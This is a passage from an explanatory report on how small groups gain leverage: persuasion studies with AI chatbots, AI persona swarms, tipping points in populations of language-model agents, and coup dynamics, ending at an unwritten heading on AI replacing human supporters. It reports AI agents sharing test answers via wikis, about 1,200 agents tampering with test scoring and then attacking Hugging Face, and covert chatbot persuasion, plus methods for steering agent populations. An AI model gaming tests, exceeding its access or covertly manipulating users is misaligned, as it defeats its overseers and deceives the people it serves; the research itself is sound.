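Radicals sometimes help moderates in the same movement. Herbert Haines found in a 1984 study that donations to moderate civil rights organisations rose as more radical Black groups became prominent in the 1960s. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the effect in two experiments with 2,772 people, published as *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group and another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying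 property, participants supported the moderate group more because it seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect.

Reading about invented groups is very different from living through a riot, and the evidence from real campaigns is less encouraging. In a 2015 study, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared nonviolent mass campaigns with and without an armed group on the same side. They found no overall benefit from the armed groups, and some sign that these groups reduced participation in the peaceful campaigns. A small radical group may therefore raise support for a moderate organisation that is clearly distinct from it, but it does more harm when the movement depends on many people feeling safe enough to join.

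## Can AI make a small group as persuasive as a large one?

The 12 men who campaigned against the slave trade needed other people's voices, numbers and labour. A small group today might use AI to persuade people one at a time, to create the appearance of many supporters, and to do organisational work cheaply. Of these uses, researchers know most about one-to-one persuasion.

### Changing minds in conversation

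In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with AI could durably weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Two larger projects then tested whether AI could change political views.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

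The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to focus on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But making more claims also led to more mistakes. When GPT-4o focused on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would shift opponents' views by about 26 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors were probably a by-product, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

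The other project, by Lin and colleagues, tested chatbots around three national elections. The American sample had 2,306 people (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. David Rand, one of the researchers, said that about one in ten respondents in those two countries switched their stated vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

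*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect on voters remained a month later. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. The largest change came in a smaller experiment with 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics (also described in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). Many voters probably had weaker views about the proposal than about Trump.

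### AI against debaters and canvassers

A small group could also train its members to persuade people themselves, but they would probably do worse than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and raised more money than they did for a charity their firm had spent seven years fundraising for.

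Speed explains much of AI's advantage over the debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was getting things wrong.

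Most of the effect had worn off after five to ten months. Among people the researchers contacted again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Members of the committed minority in the tipping models never change their minds, so a group that had one AI conversation with each person would gain few such supporters. The group might still do well in a vote held the following week.

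### From agreement to action

Tipping depends on what people do, and people who change their minds don't always act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required visiting a separate website and entering a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, respectively.

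The conversations that changed the most minds didn't produce the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, focusing on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the least effective at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

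This may be the most useful finding for a small group. Someone who agrees with a cause but hasn't acted may be just short of their threshold for acting, and a conversation of about seven minutes was often enough to move them past it. A group of ten could never call every sympathiser in a city, but software could contact many of them at once. However, signing a petition is easy and safe. A worker who could lose their job by going on strike will probably still want to know how many colleagues are striking.

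### Reaching people outside a paid study

All these experiments paid people to take part. A campaign has to find people willing to talk about politics with a machine, and there may be few of them. If it reaches 1% of a population and moves each of those people by ten points, average opinion moves by only a tenth of a point.

The people who run a popular chatbot already have an audience. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing with a randomly chosen group of them about universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. It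 opposed each user's view whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that a single open conversation produced. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted opinion by about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

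One reason was that the subject seldom came up. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of people in the hidden-persuasion group still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Being in that group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

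This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to help either. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could train a model to push harder than Velez and colleagues did, but the persuasion would then be easier to catch. The researchers cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026.

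### The appearance of many supporters

A group might have more success by changing what people believe about each other. It can do this honestly by sharing survey results, as in the Saudi experiment, but it could also use AI to invent supporters.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in January 2026) describes this danger. The paper defines an AI swarm as a set of AI-run personas that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared aim while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated similar messages on a fixed schedule, which made them easier to spot.

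A swarm could exploit the way people learn from each other. If five strangers separately recommend a restaurant, that is better evidence than one stranger recommending it five times. People who can't tell that one operator controls all five accounts will give the recommendation too much weight. A swarm could also place personas in communities that normally disagree, to make a view appear to have support on every side. Readers might then change their own opinions to fit in, or openly express views they had thought were unpopular. Some would then repeat the message alongside the fake accounts.

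Evidence already supports parts of this account. AI can write persuasive political text, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get the articles into AI companies' training data. The follow-up to Music Lab showed that people also respond to false signs of popularity.

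Schroeder and colleagues present the later steps as possibilities: thousands of personas adapting together, a false consensus that shifts public opinion, and lasting damage to elections. In a second paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were yet running influence operations at scale.

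### Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter

The best evidence on the reach of fake accounts predates modern AI. During the 2016 US election campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts under fake American identities. At least 32 million American users may have been exposed to posts from Russia-sponsored accounts in the eight months before the election.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American users to the posts that appeared in their feeds. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, political polarisation or voting.

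Concentrating messages on the same people can help, because in complex contagion people need to hear from several contacts before they change. But this operation mostly reached people who probably already supported Trump, so there was little left to change.

The Russian posts also had a lot of competition. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four of them a day, along with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. A simple formula shows how much difference such a small presence could make. If a share f of the voices a person sees are fake and all support one view, and a share p of the real voices also support it, its apparent support is

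f + (1 − f)p

Four posts out of 145 make f about 0.03, which would raise apparent support from 10% to between 12% and 13%. Raising it to 40% would require a third of all voices to be fake. Even the 12% to 13% estimate exaggerates what the typical user saw, because most users saw no Russian posts in a given week.

The study compared people who happened to see different numbers of posts, so it can't rule out small effects, and it didn't cover Facebook. Schroeder and colleagues write that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that human operators were slow and expensive. AI could make posts cheaper to produce, but voters wouldn't have more time to read them.

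### Can fake supporters start a real cascade?

Fake supporters resemble the confederates in the naming experiment, and AI personas might fill that role for something that exists mainly online, such as a slang word or a hashtag. The "buddies" in Centola's health experiment influenced people who never met them. A swarm of AI personas could imitate several such contacts at once, which would help a complex contagion spread.

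A fake crowd is a much weaker substitute for a real one when people need others to actually join them, but it can still start a real strike. Suppose 90 workers will each strike once a certain number of others are on strike, and their thresholds are 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 99. Nobody will go first. Then a group uses fake accounts to convince them that ten colleagues at another site have walked out. The worker with a threshold of 10 joins, then the worker with a threshold of 11, and so on until all 90 are on strike.

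When the workers discover the trick, each striker is left with only 89 real companions, so the ten workers with thresholds of 90 or more go back to work. The other 80 then have only 79 companions each, so ten more leave, and this continues until nobody is on strike. If all 90 workers had a threshold of 10, the strike would survive, because everyone would still have enough real companions. So a fake crowd can cause a lasting change only if enough real people would keep it going afterwards.

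A fake crowd may mislead officials more easily than it can tip a population. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many a swarm could reach directly. But the people online include many journalists, civil servants and politicians. If they mistake a swarm for public opinion, they may report its views on the radio or change a policy to suit them, and the swarm would then have influenced institutions without a tipping point in the population.

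### Cheap organisational work

AI could also do some of a campaign's routine work, such as translating leaflets, summarising news, drafting replies and writing many versions of the same message. Schroeder and colleagues expect combinations of people and AI to become a problem before autonomous swarms do. People would supply judgement, local knowledge and established accounts that others trust, and AI would produce large numbers of messages.

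Such operations already exist. One state-backed campaign published more articles when it began using AI, and readers in a survey experiment found them no less credible. A report on Rwanda describes a pro-government network on X that used AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Higher output doesn't show that a campaign changed many minds. The Pravda websites, for example, are a huge operation with few human readers. Small models that run on ordinary computers can write short political messages cheaply, but this doesn't establish the cost of a whole campaign.

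Using AI to save work could still help an honest group. If AI had done half of the organisers' work for the first No Kings protest, half as many organisers could have brought out the same crowds, doubling each one's leverage. But millions of people would still have had to turn up, and somebody the local church or union branch trusted would still have had to ask them.

### When rivals have the same tools

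A small group gains most from AI if its opponents don't have it. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues helped a small, freely available model choose persuasive replies, which made it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Cheap tools like this could help a local charity compete with a large company, but the company can use them too. If both sides reach the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out.

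Equal access to AI could also shift power to the companies that supply it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. A few people at such a company might then influence many disputes without joining any of them, although the experiment on basic income suggests that this would be hard to do quietly.

Rival swarms might remove a tipping point. In the naming-game model, two opposing committed groups produce a deadlock if both are large enough. If people can't tell fake accounts from real ones, two small organisations might create the same deadlock online with hardly any committed supporters.

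Distrust could make every campaign harder. Once people suspect that many accounts are fake, they may ignore visible support or move to private groups. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that attention might then shift back towards celebrities and other well-known people. They also warn that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots. A cascade depends on people seeing and believing that others are joining, so distrust could hurt a few unknown activists with genuine support more than a famous politician. But people might also rely more on journalists who check their facts, which would make false consensus harder to create.

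### Defences and their limits

Schroeder and colleagues recommend using several defences at once, since none is likely to be enough alone. They want to make manipulation more expensive and easier to detect, but don't expect to prevent it completely.

| Proposed defence | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Platforms search continuously for suspicious coordination, and outsiders audit the results | Swarms can adapt, and genuine grassroots campaigns also involve sudden coordinated activity |
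| Users can choose to have likely swarm posts labelled or hidden | Swarms could falsely report their opponents |
| Accounts carry stronger proof that a person is behind them | Many people lack identity documents, verified accounts can be hijacked, and dissidents may need anonymity |
| Platforms and advertisers stop paying for fake engagement | Platforms may profit from the extra activity |
| An international network of researchers publishes evidence of manipulation | It needs data from the platforms and depends on governments to act |
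| Clearly labelled AI accounts correct false claims | Governments could misuse them, and too many would crowd out human voices |

Labels may help people recognise a fake crowd, but they don't necessarily make an argument less convincing. The voters in Lin's experiments knew they were talking to AI, and it still persuaded them. Verified accounts that hide the user's name from the public could protect some dissidents, if they trust whoever verifies them.

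Hidden persuasion by a popular chatbot should be easier to detect than persuasion by a swarm of fake personas. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. Auditors can't do this with private conversations between a fake persona and a voter.

AI also performs worse in many African languages than in English, which may make fake personas less convincing in those languages. But the same weakness makes automatic detection less reliable, and a campaign can have local people correct the personas' mistakes.

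The authorities that would enforce these measures may be running fake accounts themselves. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended a network of accounts linked to the government, and Uganda then blocked access to Facebook.

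## Do populations of AI agents have tipping points?

AI agents increasingly deal with each other as well as with people. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a firm by bargaining with the supplier's agent. Large numbers of agents could settle into shared ways of doing business that nobody chose. In one simulated market, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to start a temporary price war when a rival undercut them. The price they settled on varied from run to run.

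If a population of AI agents has a tipping point, a small group could exploit it cheaply. It is hard to find people who will promote one option for months without wavering, but a programmer can make an AI agent do so with one instruction, then run as many copies as the budget allows. These copies would only have to interact with other people's agents, so the group wouldn't need to break into them.

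### The naming game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game with AI agents instead of people. A typical population had 24 agents, all running the same language model. Software paired them at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent received instructions to maximise its points and a list of up to five of its most recent encounters, but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

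All four models tested formed shared conventions without a central planner. Populations of 200 agents reached agreement in about as many rounds as small ones.

The researchers then started populations that already agreed on one of two letters and added agents committed to the other. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. The 2% result came from populations of 48, so a single committed agent was enough. With a third model, Llama 3.1, the population abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents.

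In the human version of the game, the tipping point was about a quarter of the group, but the new name was about as good as the old one. A language model may be more likely to choose one arbitrary letter than another.

### How neutral agents form a biased group

Collective bias is a group's tendency to settle on one option more often than on an equally good alternative. It can appear even when the agents show no preference individually.

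Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 agents chose between the letters Q and M. Agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. They were still evenly split in their second encounter. Agents that had matched their partner in the first encounter nearly always repeated their letter, and those that hadn't nearly always switched to the letter their partner had chosen.

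The model began to treat the two letters differently in the third encounter. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, had failed twice and seen both letters equally often. It picked M next 85% of the time. Another agent had the opposite history, playing Q and meeting M, then playing M and meeting Q. If the model had treated the letters alike, this agent would have picked Q 85% of the time, but it did so only 45% of the time.

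Across all likely histories, agents chose M about 56% of the time in their third encounter. This made M slightly more likely to produce a match, which gave agents more reason to play it again. Small differences of this kind pushed whole populations towards M, although testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed them.

### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how collective bias changes with the size of the group. Querying a language model for every choice would be too slow in a large population, so they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history. An encounter has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have

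1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different histories. Simulated agents then chose words using these recorded probabilities. Their behaviour closely matched that of live models in smaller tests.

The words came from 11 socially loaded pairs, such as "he" and "she". When agents based on GPT-4o had to agree on "African" or "White", they settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and every time in groups of 1,000. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned the other way.

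The population size at which random early matches no longer changed the outcome ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In smaller populations, a few lucky early matches can decide which word wins, so a small group could gain a lot by acting first. Flint said in an announcement by City St George's, University of London, that safety testers may be missing risks that appear only at particular population sizes.

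### Committed agents in well-connected positions

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead used the same recorded probabilities to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks, and measured critical mass in populations of 10,000. In the most unequal network, half of the agents had four or five contacts, while the best-connected 2.5% had 36 to 100.

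The median critical mass in that network depended heavily on the committed agents' positions, as it can in human networks. It was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones.

Most of this difference probably comes from how often the agents interact. In the simulations, an agent with ten times as many contacts takes part in about ten times as many encounters. The best-connected 2.5% had an average of 55 contacts, compared with 8.64 for the whole network, so they filled about

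0.025 × 55 / 8.64 ≈ 0.16

of the places in all encounters. A random 16% of agents would also fill about 16% of the places. The worst-connected 35%, with just over four contacts each, would fill about 17%. In all three cases, then, the population tipped when roughly one encounter in six was with a committed agent. A group that couldn't obtain central positions might get a similar result by making its agents more active, unless the system limits how often each one can interact.

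Thresholds varied widely around the medians. A handful of committed agents out of 10,000 overturned some conventions, while others survived until at least 95% of the population was committed. In most cases, networks were easier to tip than populations where any agent could meet any other, so tests without a network may make a system look safer than it is.

### Social influence or the model's own preference?

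A threshold of 2% could mean that agents are extremely easy to influence, or that the model already favoured the new word and needed only a slight push. The figures below, from Passaro and colleagues, are median critical masses in populations where every agent could meet every other. The "stronger" word is the one that the population tends to choose when it starts without a convention. The medians leave out conventions that collapsed without any committed agents.

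| Model | To overturn the weaker word | To overturn the stronger word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 17% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 26% | 29% |

If social influence alone set the threshold, the two columns would match. They nearly match for Phi-4, whose populations had something like an ordinary tipping point in both directions. For Llama, the threshold was more than 100 times as high in one direction as in the other, so the tiny critical mass in the lower-threshold direction mainly reflects the model's preference.

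Flint and colleagues explain the extreme cases by analysing very large populations. For some pairs of words, a population in which everyone uses the weaker word is unstable, so the slightest disturbance, whether from a committed agent or an accident, sends it towards the stronger one. Such a population has only one stable state, so it lacks one of the four marks of tipping.

Anagnou and Salge propose a related test, in which a behaviour doesn't count as a norm if many populations that start under similar conditions always end up with it. Small populations playing the naming game pass this test, though only weakly because of collective bias, while large enough ones fail it.

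De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured conformity and preference separately. They showed agents a list of everyone else's opinions and asked each agent which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory and earned no points for agreeing. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose opinion A closely followed

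P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, m is A's lead over B as a share of the population, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's preference for A. An agent with an h of 0.2 behaves as if A's lead were 20 percentage points larger than it is.

In their equations for a large population, the number of stubborn agents needed to tip it depends heavily on the model's preference. Suppose everyone has settled on B and β is 2, so that an agent with no preference follows a 75% majority 88% of the time. If the model has no preference, about 19 stubborn supporters of A for every 100 ordinary agents are enough to tip the population. If it prefers A by 0.2, four are enough, and if it prefers B by 0.2, about 40 are needed. Once its preference for A exceeds roughly 0.27, the population switches to A without any stubborn agents.

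So a low threshold does involve social influence, because the agents would have stayed with B if the others had. But a small group has that much leverage only when it pushes in a direction the model already favours. The group could measure that preference in advance by querying the model, which makes this kind of tipping point much easier to locate than one among people.

Some populations stayed tipped. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones that favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The ordinary agents changed sides and didn't change back after the stubborn ones were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change. The researchers report that fewer than 10% can be enough in some cases, but the stubborn agents in the gender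 experiment made up about 41% of the population.

They also found that more advanced models tend to follow the majority more closely. According to their equations, this would make populations harder to tip but more likely to stay tipped. If β rises from 2 to 3 in the example with no preference, tipping the population takes about 32 stubborn agents per 100 instead of 19.

### How far the results extend

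Most of this evidence comes from models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which are much older than the ones companies now deploy. The opinion experiments included a more recent model, GPT-5 mini. About 30% of the opinion pairs tested had two lasting states for GPT-5 mini, compared with more than 60% for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

The results also vary between models of a similar age. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 freely available models in the naming game, with committed groups making up 10% to 40% of the population. The smallest group that overturned the convention at least half the time was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. Two other models formed conventions that no group overturned, two never formed a convention, and one was not included in this part of the test.

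Even the layout of the instructions could matter. One model formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same information. A threshold measured with one set of instructions may therefore not apply to the same model in a different product.

Critics have also suggested that the models may just be reproducing experiments described in their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the naming game as a well-established setting for comparing AI populations with people and with theory. The odd thresholds are perhaps a better defence, since a model copying the human result would be unlikely to produce 2% in one case and 67% in another. But the models may still identify the game and have learned that its players are supposed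 to agree.

The largest simulations leave out much of what real agents do. Every agent uses the same model, chooses between two words and remembers five encounters. Live models have also played on networks, but *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) used only 16 agents at a time. Anagnou and Salge point out that the experimenters also supply the reason to agree in the naming game. An agent told to "get a good deal" may have no particular reason to match other agents' choices.

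Passaro and colleagues, citing *Indirect tipping* (Flint and others, September 2026), note that having more than two options opens indirect routes from one convention to another and changes how hard a convention is to overturn. For example, a group might first move a population to a third option that is easier to overturn. If so, thresholds measured with two words could be too high.

### Agents outside the laboratory

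The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from an accident. In the early summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions found that they could edit some small German wikis, and began leaving questions and answers there for other agents taking the same test. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but what it had written stayed on the wikis.

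De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed what 1,201 usernames wrote. The agents copied the conventions they could see, roughly in proportion to how common these were. For example, some called the fourth round of a test "R4" and others "#4", and newcomers tended to follow whichever was more common on the page. The chance that an agent used form A was about

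a + (1 − a − b)s

where s is A's share of the uses already on the page, and a and b are the chances that the agent writes A or B out of habit, whatever it sees.

Under this rule the population has no tipping point, because the response is a straight line and the share of A has only one resting point, a/(a + b). By contrast, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found in an experiment on opinions that agents kept their opinions under light peer pressure, then switched abruptly as the pressure grew. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its opinion when only a minority did. Whether AI agents have a tipping point may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

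A small group can have considerable leverage even without a tipping point. For terms that the agents had invented on the wiki, a and b added up to only about 0.09. Suppose that each is 0.045 and that every agent sees the same page. Without committed agents, the two forms end up equally common. If 5% of agents always write A, A's share settles at 68%; if 10% do, it settles at 78%. Habits such as the use of capital letters, where a and b added up to about 0.28, are harder to change. The same 5% would raise A's share from 50% to only 58%.

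De Marzo and colleagues therefore think that anyone who writes on the right page first can easily steer such a population, particularly by introducing new terms or procedures. But nobody planted a committed minority on the wiki, and the logs don't record what each agent read.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to tamper with the scoring of a test, and ended up carrying out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents cited "peers doing it" in their written reasoning as a reason to continue. In this they resemble Granovetter's rioters, who join because others have. The incident isn't evidence of a threshold, though, because it doesn't show how many agents had to take part before the others would.

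Researchers at Microsoft have observed cascades that began with a single false claim in a network of AI agents. An attacker used a trusted agent's reputation to make the claim, and other agents supported it with convincing but invented evidence. One trusted position may therefore give an attacker more influence than many ordinary ones. The same could be true on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. It had more than 1.5 million agents, according to Campbell and Knight, writing for the company Scale AI. Passaro and colleagues describe its interactions as highly hierarchical, but no one seems to have measured a critical mass there.

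There is even less evidence about groups that contain both people and AI agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues leave them to future research, and none of these experiments measured a critical mass in one. People might make such a group harder to tip because they remember what everyone did before, whereas the agents on the wiki had access only to what was on the page. A mixture of different models might also help, if their preferences differ. But if most of the agents ran the same model and interacted far more often than the people did, that model's preference could determine the convention for everyone.

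## Could AI let a handful of people seize a state?

Nobody has ever taken over a state without help. The Bolsheviks were a minority in Russia in 1917, but thousands of soldiers obeyed them. Other plotters have seized power with a few hundred troops because the rest of the army stood aside. Sufficiently advanced AI might replace a group's human supporters and might also stop everyone else from interfering.

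### How coups work without AI

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken part in coups or resisted them. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of them told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They had picked the side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that it is hard to tell during a coup whether it will succeed, and very dangerous to guess wrong.

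Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game among officers. It resembles the choice between a handshake and a fist bump, except that a mismatch can end in prison or death. Suppose that an officer who joins a failed coup loses three times as much as one who stays loyal to a government that falls. If the coup's chance of success is p, joining is the safer choice when

3(1 − p) < p

so p must be more than 75%. The officer's opinion of the government doesn't appear in the calculation, because one officer's choice will hardly affect who wins. If every officer thinks the coup has a 60% chance, they all stay loyal and it fails. If a broadcast convinces them that the chance is 80%, they all join and it succeeds.

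This is why plotters try to look as if they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined them, according to a review in Australian Outlook. Singh argues that plotters who seize a radio station should announce that the important commanders are on their side, rather than argue that their cause is just. The announcement may become true once enough commanders believe it.

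The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though the plotters started from a strong position. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. But state television spent hours showing the ballet *Swan Lake*, which suggested that something was wrong but not that anyone had won. Sergei Filatov, a lawmaker, flew back from holiday to help defend the Russian parliament and began by turning on all its printers and copiers, according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Ally Saw Swan Lake as Call to Arms*.

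In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, the plotters had much more military power than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army, partly with false information, that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed after three days.

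In ADST's *End of an Era* (2014), an oral history of the period, one contributor blames the plotters' lack of conviction instead. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people who expect their troops to disobey are likely to hesitate.

### How often coups succeed

About half of recorded coup attempts succeed. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its leader. In 227 of them, or 49.7%, the plotters held power for at least seven days. A later version of the data, reproduced in *Coups and Regimes*, has 491 attempts, of which 49.9% succeeded. The rate varies greatly between countries. Nine of Haiti's 13 attempts succeeded, and none of Venezuela's 13 did.

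A person only considering a coup has worse odds than this. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, so their data excludes conspiracies that fell apart or that the police discovered before anyone acted.

Senior officers succeed at coups much more often than junior ones. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) found that attempts by officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for other officers. This fits Singh's theory, since a general can more easily convince colleagues that the army has changed sides. But generals may also be better at judging when they have enough support, and may wait until they have it.

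Coup attempts fell from around a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year after 2010, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* Six coups succeeded in the 12 months to February 2022, but Singh argued in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that several coup-prone countries had happened to have attempts at about the same time. According to Singh, quoted in Inkstick Media's *When Putsch Comes to Shove* (2022), these countries shared recent successful coups, low economic development, and governments that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian.

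Singh's account probably gives too little weight to ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups the book examines in detail took place in Ghana, and Orbach describes cases from elsewhere that fit the account less well. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think they would win. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress the rebellion, and its support disappeared. In Turkey in 2016, rebels broadcast from a major television station, which Singh's account suggests should have helped them. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. *Turkey* (2017), an article in the Journal of Democracy, adds that the ruling party's control of conventional and social media helped it to mobilise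 people.

These cases change Singh's theory more than they refute it. An emperor's order or a crowd around a tank can decide a coup partly by changing what officers expect other officers to do.

Even a dictator depends on other people. A few battalions may be enough to take the capital, but only if the others stay in their barracks. The new ruler then needs police officers, civil servants and workers to keep cooperating, as any government does.

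### How AI could replace human supporters

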